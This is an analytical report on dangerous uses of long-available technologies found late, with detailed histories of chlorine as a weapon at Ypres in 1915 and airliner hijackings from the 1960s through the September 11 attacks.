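# Late discovery of dangerous new uses for long-available technologies

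## What counts as a late discovery of a dangerous use

In this report, a dangerous use counts as a late discovery if it is radically different from the technology's ordinary purpose and nobody found it until the technology had been in use for years or decades. The motor vehicle is an example. Passenger car registrations in the United States rose from 8,000 in 1900 to about 8.2 million in 1920 (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, FRED, *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States*). Cars killed people by accident from early on, but driving one into a crowd on purpose seems to have come much later. The earliest such attack that Jenkins and Butterworth could trace in *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (2025) took place in 1964. The worst of the attacks in Europe between 2016 and 2018 came on 14 July 2016, when a man drove a lorry through a Bastille Day crowd in Nice and killed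 86 people.

### Three tests

A case counts as a late discovery if the technology was already widely available, the new use differed in kind from the technology's purpose, and the harm was serious.

Without the availability test, the term would cover every weapon ever developed in a laboratory. Availability also matters because attackers often use what is easy to get. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin found that insurgents have historically adapted common technology in unexpected ways rather than using cutting-edge technology, according to a War on the Rocks review of her work. An American Physical Society (APS) review quotes her list of traits that make a technology attractive to terrorists, including "accessible", "simple to use" and "given to unexpected uses". Her list applies to small groups with small budgets. An army can obtain materials that no private person could buy, so "widely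 available" has to include materials that factories or hospitals handle every day.

The test of difference in kind is the hard one to apply, because almost any object can hurt somebody. In *A Note on the Definition of “Dual Use”* (2009), the philosopher of science John Forge points out that people have always known scissors can stab. He was defining a different term, but his example applies here too, since a stabbing with scissors is not a discovery. One practical check is whether the precautions against the known dangers would have stopped the new use. Driving tests, speed limits and drink-driving laws would not have stopped people from using cars as weapons, because those measures work on drivers who would rather not hit anyone.

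Dynamite is a borderline case. Alfred Nobel developed it in 1867, and builders and miners bought nearly all of it. But both sides used it in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, as the blogger dynomight recounts in *Maybe there's a pattern here?* The armies still used it to blow things apart and changed only the target. It therefore probably fails the check above, though a reader who gives more weight to the difference between a quarry and a battlefield could reasonably count it as a late discovery.

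Deaths are the clearest case of harm, but a test that counted only deaths would be too narrow. *Concept of Dual Use*, a chapter in a series on ethics, compares three definitions of dual use and favors the one that includes large-scale harm done without any weapon. A similarly broad test makes sense here, because someone who locks a hospital out of its records does serious harm without a weapon. When a researcher finds the dangerous use before any attacker does and nobody gets hurt, the test has to apply to the harm that the use would plausibly have caused. An estimate of that harm deserves less confidence than a count of deaths.

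### Three things that look similar

Asbestos was in ordinary use for decades before most of the public understood that its fibres cause lung disease and cancer. This was a late discovery of a danger but not of a new use, because workers fell ill while mining, weaving and installing the material as its makers intended. The distinction matters for anyone looking for such harms ahead of time. Doctors can find a side effect by following the health of people who use a product normally, but this would not have revealed vehicle ramming.

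The atomic bomb doesn't count as a late discovery because the technology behind it had not long been available. According to dynomight, the physicist Leo Szilárd ran experiments in New York which indicated that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and he saw at once that a weapon might follow. He enlisted Einstein for their 1939 letter, and the first test explosion took place on 16 July 1945. There was no long period of harmless everyday use before Szilárd recognized the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of inventions to balls drawn from an urn, a few of them ruinous, fits the bomb much better than it fits the car.

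A known misuse can also grow without becoming a new kind of misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the expansion of existing threats from the introduction of new ones. Its example of expansion is spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive message for one particular victim. Automating the research and writing would let more people do this, faster and against more targets, but the method would stay the same. The paper classes the use of a speech synthesiser to imitate a real person's voice as a new threat, because most people cannot mimic a voice convincingly.

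Brundage and colleagues count the Islamic State's attacks with cheap hobby drones as the expansion of an existing threat, which is fair, since bombing from the air is old. This report counts them as a late discovery because its test is whether the use is new for the technology, and for someone who sells hobby drones, these attacks are a startling new use of the product. The attack in Nice killed many people, but it was not a late discovery by this test, because that misuse was already known.

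### When to stop the clock

Latency is the time between a technology becoming available in usable form and its dangerous use. It can be measured to any of three dates: the first idea (when somebody conceives of the use), the first act (when somebody carries it out), or the wide spread (when many people do). Writers can easily switch between these dates without noticing, which changes the latency a good deal. For example, suppose two hypothetical technologies both went on general sale in year 0.

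| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| First idea | year 10 | year 40 |
| First act | year 60 | year 45 |
| Wide spread | year 65 | year 90 |

A has the shorter latency when measured to the first idea (10 years against 40) or to wide spread (65 against 90), but B has the shorter latency when measured to the first act (45 against 60). With A, fifty years passed between the idea and the first act, so something other than a lack of imagination was holding people back. With B, somebody acted within five years of the idea, but another 45 years passed before many others followed.

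Real cases are harder to date. *Smashing Into Crowds* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2019) counted 184 vehicle rammings since 1963, of which 128 (70%) had happened since the start of 2014. Their later paper dates the first known attack to 1964, but the difference hardly matters. If the car became widely available around 1920, the latency is about 44 years to the first known attack and about 94 years to when such attacks became widespread. Counting from 1900 adds twenty years to both figures. The date when someone first thought of such an attack is unknown, because people seldom write these ideas down.

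Most of these figures are best read as upper limits, because an earlier idea or act may have left no record. Jenkins and Butterworth note that many rammings get little press coverage. Minor attacks from the 1970s are presumably harder to find than those from 2017, so some of the apparent surge after 2014 may come from better records. Measuring wide spread also requires choosing a threshold, such as ten attacks or a hundred.

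Sometimes people think of a dangerous use as soon as a technology appears. According to dynomight, the Brazilian aviation pioneer Alberto Santos-Dumont published a book on airships in 1904 that presented war as their main practical use. The latency of military flight, measured to the first idea, is therefore close to zero, and the bomber does not count as a late discovery. The use of hijacked passenger aircraft as weapons could count as one.

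### Dual use

A technology is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends or, in an older and narrower sense, if it has both civilian and military uses. Brundage and colleagues give both senses when they apply the term to AI.

The broad sense covers nearly everything. Forge argues that a merely theoretical bad use should not be enough to make an item dual use, because the category would then be too large to regulate. Under his definition, an item whose main purpose was never weapons is dual use if there is a sufficiently high risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone will put it into an improvised one. Both conditions depend on time and place. Forge counts scissors as dual use between an airport's security screen and its baggage claim. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser, but Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate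 its supply because bomb-makers have also used it.

Forge's definition suits this subject in that its dependence on context allows a technology to become dual use long after its invention. But it is restricted to weapons, and Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) object in *Creative Uses of IT* that this leaves out technologies that do harm without being weapons. The objection is strong here because the restriction would exclude extortion using encryption and most software flaws.

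Forge also distinguishes things from knowledge. Off-the-shelf things are used in improvised weapons, and a government that fails to control their supply this year can try again next year. Knowledge lets people design purpose-built weapons, and it can't be taken back once it is released. A late discovery often involves both an object that has long been on sale and new knowledge of what else it can do.

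Dual use is a lasting property of a technology, while a late discovery is an event with a date. A technology can be labeled dual use before anyone has thought of the use that will matter. According to Riebe and colleagues, encryption was the first information technology that governments regulated as dual use. After the Second World War, the United States restricted trade in it because it was mainly of military value. Those rules controlled who could obtain encryption, and they did not help companies whose files criminals had encrypted for ransom.

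### Missing complements

Sometimes a dangerous use comes late because it lacks a complement, meaning a second technology, service or skill without which the use does not work or is not worthwhile. Nitroglycerin is an example, although its first large market was peaceful. Ascanio Sobrero made it in 1847, found it too volatile to use as an explosive and turned to medicine. By dynomight's account, Nobel did not find a dependable way to set it off until 1863, so quarries could not use it for sixteen years.

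The closest idea to a missing complement in Cronin's list, as APS quotes it, is that terrorists favour technologies from a cluster which they can combine "to magnify overall effects". The idea of a missing complement is stricter, because without the complement there is no effect to magnify.

A long latency does not by itself show that a technology was safe or that people overlooked a dangerous use, because the use may have depended on a complement that arrived later. Suppose a technology goes on sale in year 0, its complement appears in year 50 and the first attack comes in year 55. The latency to the first act is 55 years, but the use was practical for only the last five, so attackers found it fairly quickly.

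The car, by contrast, had all the complements it needed by the 1920s, when drivers, vehicles and crowds were all present. Jenkins and Butterworth observe that none of the terrorist groups that emerged in the late 1960s and early 1970s used vehicle ramming. They attribute this to the groups' preference for bombs and guns, which the groups saw as the proper weapons of revolution and war. If they are right, the delay came from taste and habit, and nobody could have predicted its end by watching the technology.

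### Who makes the discovery

Attackers, defenders and the technology's own makers can all make the discovery, and it matters a great deal which of them gets there first.

When an attacker discovers a dangerous use, the public usually learns of it from the attack, so the date of the first attack is the only one on record. The discoverer need not be a terrorist, a soldier or part of a shared plan. Jenkins and Butterworth found that terrorists had adopted vehicle ramming from earlier incidents, and that mentally unstable people carried out 91 of the 184 attacks. From 2010 on, Al-Qaeda and later ISIS urged their followers to attack with vehicles, but the first appeals produced no discernible response. Example did seem to matter, since the attacks came in clusters and one apparently inspired the next even when the attackers' motives were quite different.

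A defender is someone who looks for dangerous uses in order to prevent them, such as a security researcher or a government laboratory. Defenders can give a warning before anyone is hurt, but a public warning also reaches people who had not thought of the attack. A defender also cannot be sure of having been first, since an attacker who knew of the use would have good reason to keep it secret. The two sides may use the same tools. Brundage and colleagues point out that systems that examine software for vulnerabilities can be used for both attack and defence.

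The makers know the technology best and can sometimes alter or withdraw it. They also have sales to protect, and they tend to test a product for its intended purpose. Makers can also be defenders, as when a company hires people to attack its own product.

### The seven cases

The seven cases that follow differ in who made the discovery, how long it took and whether anyone could fix the problem. Attackers made the discovery in the cases of chlorine gas, airliners and poisoned Tylenol capsules. Criminals and academic researchers both have a claim to the discovery about encryption. Security researchers revealed flaws that had been in processors and software for years, and scientists who worked with a drug-discovery model tested whether it would propose poisons. Users, outside researchers and developers have all found things about language models that nobody knew at release.

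The delays range from decades in the older cases to months in some of the recent ones. Some of the dangerous uses have a practical remedy, such as sealing bottles or locking cockpit doors. Others are harder to prevent, because nobody can change the chemistry of chlorine or recall an open-weight model, an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run.

All seven are on the list because someone discovered a dangerous use, so they are a poor guide to how often such discoveries occur. The list leaves out technologies that people have used for a century without finding a dangerous second use, either because none exists or because nobody has found it yet.

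## Chlorine as a weapon, 1915

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, Belgium, released about 150 tons of chlorine and let the wind carry it over the French trenches. People had been bleaching with chlorine for more than a century. This is the oldest of the seven cases, and whether it counts as a discovery is debatable, because inventors had for decades been urging armies to use poisonous gases.

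### When chlorine became available

The Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele first made chlorine in 1774. Within about fifteen years textile workers were bleaching cloth with it, and in the nineteenth century doctors and city authorities used chlorine compounds as disinfectants. People who handled the gas knew it was dangerous to breathe. According to Smart's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Research and Development During the Civil War*, the Scottish chemist John Stenhouse designed a charcoal mask in 1854 that protected the wearer against chlorine, and several large chemical manufacturers in London apparently used it.

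Most users had no reason to transport the gas itself. Bleachers made it on site or bought bleaching powder, a compound of chlorine and lime. Chemists had been able to liquefy small amounts of chlorine since 1823, but German manufacturers did not begin to sell the liquid in bulk until the late 1880s. The liquid takes up several hundred times less space than the gas, so an army could then have moved tons of it to a front line.

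The attack at Ypres came 141 years after Scheele first made chlorine in 1774, about 130 years after bleachers began using it and about 27 years after liquid chlorine became available in bulk. The last figure is the best measure of the delay, since a large cloud attack needed tons of liquid chlorine. But people could identify that starting point only in hindsight. Someone in 1880 who asked how long chlorine had existed without becoming a weapon would have counted from 1774 or from the first bleachers, and would have found the long gap reassuring.

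### Proposals that armies refused or ignored

The use of poisonous fumes in war is ancient. Joy's *Historical Aspects of Medical Defense Against Chemical Warfare* recounts how Sparta's allies drove the Athenians out of a fort at Delium in 423 BC with the smoke of burning sulphur and pitch. In 1812 the British naval officer Thomas Cochrane proposed sending ships full of burning sulphur towards French ports. The Admiralty rejected the plan as impractical and contrary to the rules of warfare.

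During the Crimean War, the chemist Lyon Playfair proposed that the British fire cyanide-filled shells at the Russian fortress of Sevastopol. According to Stephenson's *Stink Vessels*, the agent was "cyanide of cacodyl", a compound of arsenic and cyanide. The War Office refused because it considered this "as bad as poisoning the enemy's water supply". Playfair found the objection incomprehensible, since armies already filled shells with molten metal, which killed people horribly, and he believed his vapour would kill without suffering. The refusal Joy quotes is a moral one and doesn't show whether the shells would have worked.

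On 5 April 1862, during the American Civil War, the New York schoolteacher John Doughty wrote to the Secretary of War, Edwin Stanton, to propose using chlorine as a weapon. He enclosed a drawing of an artillery shell with one compartment for liquid chlorine and another for explosive. He pointed out that the gas was heavier than air and would sink onto entrenched soldiers, and he argued that it would make battles less bloody and more decisive. The Abraham Lincoln Presidential Library and Museum writes in *Abraham Lincoln and the Tools of War* that he sent Lincoln a diagram in May, so he may have tried twice.

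Doughty's idea seems to have been ignored, and historians have found no written reply. Smart thinks the letter probably went to the army's chief of ordnance, James Ripley, whom one writer called "congenitally immune to new ideas". Even a more receptive officer would have had trouble finding the chlorine, because nobody sold liquid chlorine in bulk in 1862. Each shell was to hold two or three quarts, so it would have taken more than 30,000 shells to deliver the quantity that the Germans released at Ypres.

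Two years later Forrest Shepherd, a professor of agricultural chemistry, proposed a method closer to the one used in 1915. While the two armies were stuck in trenches outside Petersburg, Virginia, he wrote to Lincoln suggesting that a light breeze could carry a low cloud of hydrochloric acid over the Confederate lines. He expected it to leave the defenders coughing and unable to aim, without killing them. Smart notes that a potent cloud would have required large amounts of acid. The letter was apparently filed and forgotten. By 1864, Americans had separately proposed chlorine as the agent and a drifting cloud as the way to deliver it.

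### What had changed by 1915

The most obvious change was that the armies on the Western Front had dug trenches by the end of 1914, and neither side could break through. Friedrich and James (2017) write in *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* that in September 1914 an officer at the German Supreme Command, probably Max Bauer, suggested chemical weapons to its chief, Erich von Falkenhayn. Falkenhayn set up a committee of scientists, industrialists and officers.

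Both sides tried irritants first, and they failed. The French had fired tear gas from rifle grenades since August 1914 with almost no effect, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* (2016). The Germans tried a sneezing powder against the British that autumn and a tear gas, xylyl bromide, against the Russians in January 1915, but too little of the tear gas evaporated in the winter cold. Falkenhayn then decided to use a lethal chemical.

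Germany was also short of ammunition. It made its explosives from Chilean saltpetre, which the British blockade threatened to cut off. The blockade did not affect chlorine in the same way. According to a medical note, *Poison Gases in Trench Warfare* (1917), Germany produced chlorine cheaply and in large amounts as a by-product of other industries. German firms made 90% of the world's dyes, but they had lost many foreign customers because of the war, so they had spare capacity.

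Fritz Haber connected the industry to the army. He directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin and had found a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air. From the first weeks of the war, he advised the Ministry of War. He joined Falkenhayn's committee after its early failures and proposed chlorine, because it was heavier than air and would sink into trenches. Friedrich and James report that he would have preferred to deliver it in shells. He settled for cylinders because the army needed to save ammunition. He also got scientists, including meteorologists, appointed as officers in the new gas units.

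Much of the high command found the weapon distasteful, and Falkenhayn doubted that it would work. Berthold von Deimling and Emil Ilse, the generals in charge of operations in Flanders, agreed to try it. Deimling later wrote that war was self-defence and "knows no rules". Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army further south, objected that the prevailing winds came from the west, so the Allies would benefit more from the method if they copied it.

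### The Hague Declaration

A treaty also restricted gas weapons. At the Hague in 1899, governments including Germany's agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The International Committee of the Red Cross publishes the text as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*.

Read literally, this promise did not cover gas released from a cylinder dug into a trench, because the cylinder is not a projectile, or a shell that scatters shrapnel as well as gas, because the shell has more than one object. It also bound the signatories only towards each other, and it lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined either side. Jürgen Renn's introduction to *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) describes how people involved argued after the war that the Hague rules did not cover gas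 from fixed installations, or that military necessity excused a breach.

The argument about cylinders is weak because the Declaration was not the only rule that applied. *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, a commentary published on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, points out that the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 separately prohibited poison (Article 23(a)) and material that causes unnecessary suffering (Article 23(e)). The ban on poison applied however the poison reached the enemy. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a recent review of the treaties, calls Ypres a clear violation of the Hague agreements.

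The legal argument probably had little effect on the choice of cylinders, since Haber wanted shells and accepted cylinders because ammunition was short. By 1916 both sides were firing lethal gas shells in large numbers, which was much closer to what the Declaration was written to prevent.

### 22 April 1915

The gas units reached Ypres in February and dug in 5,730 cylinders along about 6 km of front. They had never tried the weapon at full scale, because the army had called off a test near Cologne in January as too dangerous. On 2 April a small trial release seriously injured Haber and Bauer. The units then abandoned seven attempts because of unfavourable wind, before it turned on the afternoon of 22 April.

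The cloud drifted over French territorial and Algerian troops, who had no protection. Those who could run did, and the line collapsed. The Germans took more than 50 guns, over 1,800 prisoners and ground they held for two and a half years.

The death toll is uncertain. Popular accounts still repeat a high wartime count of 5,000 dead and 10,000 wounded. Friedrich and James cite reports of about 1,000 dead and 5,000 injured, and Joy estimates perhaps 800 dead and 2,500 to 3,000 incapacitated. A careful count was hardly possible at the time, because the defenders fled in panic and the Germans occupied the ground where many of the dead lay. The Allies also had little reason to question a large number, since they wanted to turn opinion in the neutral United States against Germany. The lower estimates seem more credible.

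The Germans had opened a gap in the line but had too few troops to push through it. Joy gives two reasons for the shortage. The high command distrusted the weapon, which it saw partly as an idea civilian professors had pressed on it, and it had sent reserves to the Russian front while the gas units waited for the wind. Falkenhayn wrote afterwards that he had meant the attack mainly to hide those troop movements, and conceded that the necessary reserves were not ready. Because of the high command's doubts, Germany lost the advantage of surprise, which it could have only once.

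### Masks and new gases

Two days later, Canadian troops with improvised protection held out against a second cloud. The British army issued soaked cotton pads in May and 2.5 million chemically treated flannel hoods in June. Harold Hartley, a chemist who served as a British gas officer, later said the army had protection within three weeks, although soldiers who wore the early pads still complained of choking.

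After several cabinet meetings, the British also decided to retaliate. On 25 September 1915, at Loos in northern France, they planned to release 150 tons of chlorine from 5,500 cylinders, close to the amount the Germans had used at Ypres. The air was almost still, and the gas helped the advance in some places but lingered around the British trenches in others. Over three days it injured 2,639 of their own men and killed seven.

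After that, each side looked for gases that would defeat the other's masks.

| First use | New gas | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| April 1915 | Chlorine | Improvised masks within days, then treated pads and hoods |
| December 1915 (against the British) | Phosgene | Hoods with new chemicals, then a respirator with a charcoal filter, which all British troops had by January 1917 |
| July 1917 | Mustard gas | Respirators prevented most deaths, but the liquid and vapour burned skin through clothing |

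Smart dates the discovery of phosgene to 1812 and of mustard gas to 1822, so chemists had known about both of the new gases for about a century. The change was in search effort, the amount of skilled work put into looking for new uses. By the end of 1917 Haber's institute had grown to about 1,500 scientists and support staff, all of them working on gas weapons and protection. The British opened a research station at Porton Down in 1916 and examined 147 toxic substances there.

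Mustard gas caused more British casualties in its first three weeks (14,276) than all earlier gas attacks combined, but it killed relatively few of the people it injured. British casualty stations admitted 160,970 gas cases between July 1917 and November 1918, about three quarters of them from mustard gas, and 1,859 of the patients died. Even when masks worked, soldiers who had to wear them for hours became exhausted and fought badly. For this reason, armies kept using gas after it could no longer open a gap in enemy lines, and by the end of the war gas shells made up about half of the ammunition German artillery fired.

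Estimates of gas casualties for the whole war vary widely. 1914-1918-online gives 496,000 killed and wounded for France, Germany, Britain and the United States, the countries with dependable records. Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War* lists nearly 1.3 million casualties across all countries, including about 91,000 deaths. Russia accounts for over a third of the casualties and more than half of the deaths, but historians dispute the Russian figures. Half a million casualties is therefore best treated as a minimum, and the number of deaths is much less certain.

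Governments returned to the problem in 1925, at a conference in Geneva on the international arms trade. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes how the negotiators ran into the dual-use problem when they tried to control toxic chemicals that could serve as weapons. An export ban on chlorine would have harmed ordinary industry. On 17 June they signed the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of poisonous gases in war regardless of how an army delivers them. *Chemical Weapons Use Doctrine in the 20th Century* notes that the protocol did not cover development, production or stockpiling.

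### Whether this was a discovery

There is a good case that nobody discovered anything in 1915. Doughty had described chlorine as a weapon 53 years earlier, before the liquid was sold in bulk, so the latency from bulk supply to first idea is negative. The governments that signed the Hague Declaration had foreseen gas shells clearly enough to renounce them, and Germany, France and Britain all researched chemical weapons before the war, according to Jones in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*. On this view, the new elements were supply, motive and permission. Once there was a motive, they came together quickly, and the attack took place only about seven months after the suggestion to Falkenhayn.

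But nobody knew that a chlorine cloud would break a defended line. Falkenhayn doubted it so much that he kept no reserves ready. The British had known about the German preparations for several days and assumed the attempt would fail. A charcoal mask that worked against chlorine had existed since 1854, but no army had thought it worth issuing. Armies changed what they did because both sides had seen an old idea succeed after expecting it to fail.

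Ypres counts as a late discovery if we date the discovery by the first use. The Germans learned there that the old idea worked. Anyone else who saw or heard of the attack learned this too, along with the method, and the British had copied it within about five months.

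## Airliners, from hijackings to September 11

Hijackers have put airliners to three dangerous uses. In the 1960s most wanted to reach another country or win publicity, in 1971 some began to demand ransoms, and on 11 September 2001 hijackers flew airliners into buildings. Escape, publicity and ransom were of little use to a hijacker who died in a crash, so airlines and governments assumed that hijackers wanted to live and prepared accordingly. That assumption held up well for decades, and the attacks of 2001 depended on it.

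### Escape and publicity

On 1 May 1961 a hijacker seized a National Airlines plane flying from Miami to Key West and diverted it to Cuba. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, by the economist Landes, identifies this as the first recorded hijacking of a US-registered airliner, although there had been earlier hijackings in Eastern Europe and Cuba. Seven more American cases followed by the end of 1967, and another 124 between 1968 and 1972. In 1969, 96% of the hijackers were trying to reach Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution.

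For a while the airlines treated these diversions as a nuisance. According to Reason's *Skyjackings Like the Egypt Air Takeover Tuesday Were Once Common*, by 1968 every airliner carried charts of the Caribbean in case it had to go to Havana, and Cuba charged an average of $7,500 to return an aircraft. The State Department proposed free one-way flights to Cuba for anyone who wanted to go, but the Cuban government refused. *The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013) says the airlines had enough political influence to block any security measure that might inconvenience their customers. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, convened a task force on hijacking in February 1969, it therefore had to look for measures that most travellers would not notice.

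Political groups hijacked airliners more for publicity than to reach a destination. In July 1968 the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP) seized an El Al flight from Rome and forced it to land in Algiers, beginning what OODA Loop describes as the longest hijacking on record. In September 1970 the group took three airliners to a desert airstrip in Jordan and blew them up after everyone was off. The PFLP could exchange the hostages for prisoners, and the world's press followed what happened to them. Fahey and LaFree studied hijackings between 1948 and 2007 and found that measures of publicity distinguished terrorist hijackings from the others.

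Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, compiled 1,101 hijacking attempts worldwide between 1931 and 2003. The yearly total first exceeded ten in 1968.

| | Flights from US airports | Flights from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 20 | 15 |
| Peak year | 39 (1969) | 64 (1970) |
| Low point after the peak | 2 (1973) | 14 (1975) |

These figures include private aircraft and failed attempts. Landes counted only airliners, so his totals for the United States are slightly lower.

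### Ransom and imitation

In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper threatened to blow up a Northwest Orient airliner between Portland and Seattle. He collected $200,000, left the plane by parachute and was never caught. Landes counted seventeen later hijackers who also demanded money and a parachute, with ransom demands averaging over $300,000. None escaped. Police caught five after they jumped and captured nine others, one of whom had been shot, and the remaining three were shot dead. Manufacturers modified the rear doors of the Boeing 727 and the DC-9 so that nobody could open them in flight. By the end of 1972 the attempts had stopped.

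Holden (1986), in *The contagiousness of aircraft highjacking*, tested whether hijackings lead to more hijackings. According to Dugan and colleagues, he mathematically modeled attempts in the United States from 1968 to 1972 and defined contagion as a rise in the rate of new attempts after an earlier one. He separated hijackings for transport from those for extortion, and successes from failures. Each successful transport hijacking led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days, and each successful extortion hijacking led to an average of two, with a median delay of 44 days. By his estimate, contagion accounted for 53% of the transport attempts and 85% of the extortion attempts. Failed hijackings had no contagion effect, and successful ones led only to attempts of the same type.

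By these averages, each transport hijacking would have produced fewer than one successor even if all of them had succeeded, so the wave would have died out without people who came up with the idea independently or had some other reason to act. A wave of extortion hijackings could have sustained itself if at least half of the attempts had succeeded. Holden probably counted more successes than Landes did, because the FAA's definition of success included a hijacker who parachuted away and was not arrested immediately.

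In a model like this, a cluster with a shared cause, such as a change in Cuban policy or a burst of political unrest, can look like imitation. But Dugan and colleagues used a different method, modelling the number of days until the next attempt, and found a similar pattern in 826 hijackings worldwide up to 1985. New attempts came sooner after several successes close together. Potential hijackers seem to have learned from what worked, much as armies did after Ypres.

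### Screening from 1973

From 5 January 1973, US airlines had to search all passengers and their carry-on luggage electronically for weapons. In February the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial, and the FAA required police officers at every passenger checkpoint. Landes estimated that without mandatory screening there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976, in addition to the eleven that took place. An earlier version of his study, *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* (1977), put the added cost of screening over those four years at $194 million, not counting passengers' time.

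Landes tested whether hijacking was a fad that would have ended anyway, as some observers thought, by checking whether American arrest rates and sentences also predicted hijackings abroad. They should have if the fall in the United States merely coincided with the end of a worldwide fad, but they did not. This is reasonable evidence that deterrence mattered, though it is hard to tell which measure reduced hijackings most because several came into force within a month.

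Dugan and colleagues also found that the measures they studied made non-terrorist hijackings less likely but had no significant effect on terrorist ones. People willing to die had less to fear from arrest. This distinction was easy to overlook in the United States, because there were no recorded hijacking attempts there for eight years from 1992, and a man who tried in 2000 never got airborne.

### Expecting a negotiation

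By 2001 American airline crews were trained in the Common Strategy. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, this meant accommodating hijackers' demands, landing safely and letting the police or the military take over. The strategy was based on scores of real hijackings, and in the FAA's records, the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. But the strategy assumed that hijackers had something to negotiate for, and one FAA official told the Commission that it did not account for suicide hijackings.

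Other precautions rested on similar assumptions. Airport checkpoints allowed knives with blades under four inches, and the FAA had rejected a ban on all knives in 1993, partly because extra alarms would have worsened congestion. A computer system selected passengers who might pose a risk, but selection affected only their checked bags. On 11 September it selected Mohamed Atta, who would fly the first plane into the World Trade Center, and the airline kept his bags off the plane until he had boarded. Holding the bags would have stopped a bomber who planned to stay behind, but Atta intended to be on board.

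A stronger cockpit door would not have helped much either. When somebody proposed reinforced doors in early 2001, the chairman of the pilots' union security committee replied that he would open even a vault if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. His answer made sense if opening the door might save the attendant. Under the Common Strategy, crews were supposed to cooperate with hijackers, which helped the attackers.

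The hijackers took advantage of this. On American Airlines Flight 11, one of them told the passengers to stay quiet and said everything would be okay. On United Airlines Flight 93, a hijacker announced the plane was returning to the airport, although the passengers apparently never heard him. The Commission concluded that such announcements were meant to deceive.

The attackers also needed the missing complement, a pilot who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Terrorists had hijacked planes for decades and had carried out suicide bombings with trucks and a boat, but no terrorist group had used a suicide pilot in a large jet before 2001. *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect* (Rasmussen and Hafez, 2010) describes the attacks as a merger of hijacking and suicide bombing. Al-Qaeda got its pilots by sending recruits to ordinary flight schools.

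### Earlier attempts and warnings

The idea of using an airliner as a weapon dates back to at least February 1974, when Samuel Byck tried to seize one at Baltimore and crash it into the White House to kill President Nixon. He died before the plane left the ground. US airlines had been flying large jets since 1958, so the idea took at most 16 years to appear, and the first completed attack, in 2001, came after about 43 years.

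*Foresight-and Hindsight*, chapter 11 of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes how an Algerian group hijacked an airliner in 1994, most likely to blow it up over Paris but possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In early 1995 Abdul Hakim Murad, an accomplice in a plot to bomb airliners from Manila, told Philippine authorities that he and Ramzi Yousef had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 US intelligence received two uncorroborated reports, one of a group of Libyans who hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center and one of a plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city.

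Several American officials wrote about or rehearsed the possibility of terrorists using an aircraft as a weapon. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need rules of engagement from the president, and there was no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

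In early August 1999, the FAA's intelligence office listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways Osama bin Laden's followers might attack. The analysts thought it unlikely and called it "an option of last resort". They wrongly assumed that the hijackers would want to bargain for the release of Omar Abdel Rahman and other imprisoned extremists, which a suicide hijacking would give them no chance to do.

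Planners at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which defends the continent's airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped the idea early on because they thought it was too unrealistic and would distract too much from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. NORAD did practise against other aircraft used as weapons, but it assumed they would come from abroad, leaving time to identify them and send up interceptors.

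The idea was slow to influence aviation security experts. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, President Clinton appointed a commission under Vice President Al Gore to examine aviation security. The commission consulted experts inside and outside government, but its final report in 1997 did not mention suicide hijackings or the use of aircraft as weapons. The report focused mostly on bombs on planes, as did the FAA. This was a sensible priority given the available record, which included no attack like those of September 11.

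### A method that nobody applied

After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies developed methods for avoiding surprise attacks, mainly by the Soviet Union. The 9/11 Commission reduced these methods to four steps, compared them with what the government had done about the threat of aircraft being used as weapons, and found that no one had carried out any of the steps.

| Step | What was missing for aircraft |
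|---|---|
| Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack | The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not analyse how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon |
| Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities | The Center had no list of signs, such as suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets |
| Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible | No agency had instructions to look for them |
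| Adopt defences, or at least arrange an earlier warning | Neither intelligence nor aviation experts studied the defences against a plane under terrorist control |

The Commission believed that an analysis from the enemy's point of view would soon have identified the shortage of suicide pilots as the main obstacle to such an attack, making flight training an obvious thing to watch. It concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried", except in the study of al-Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

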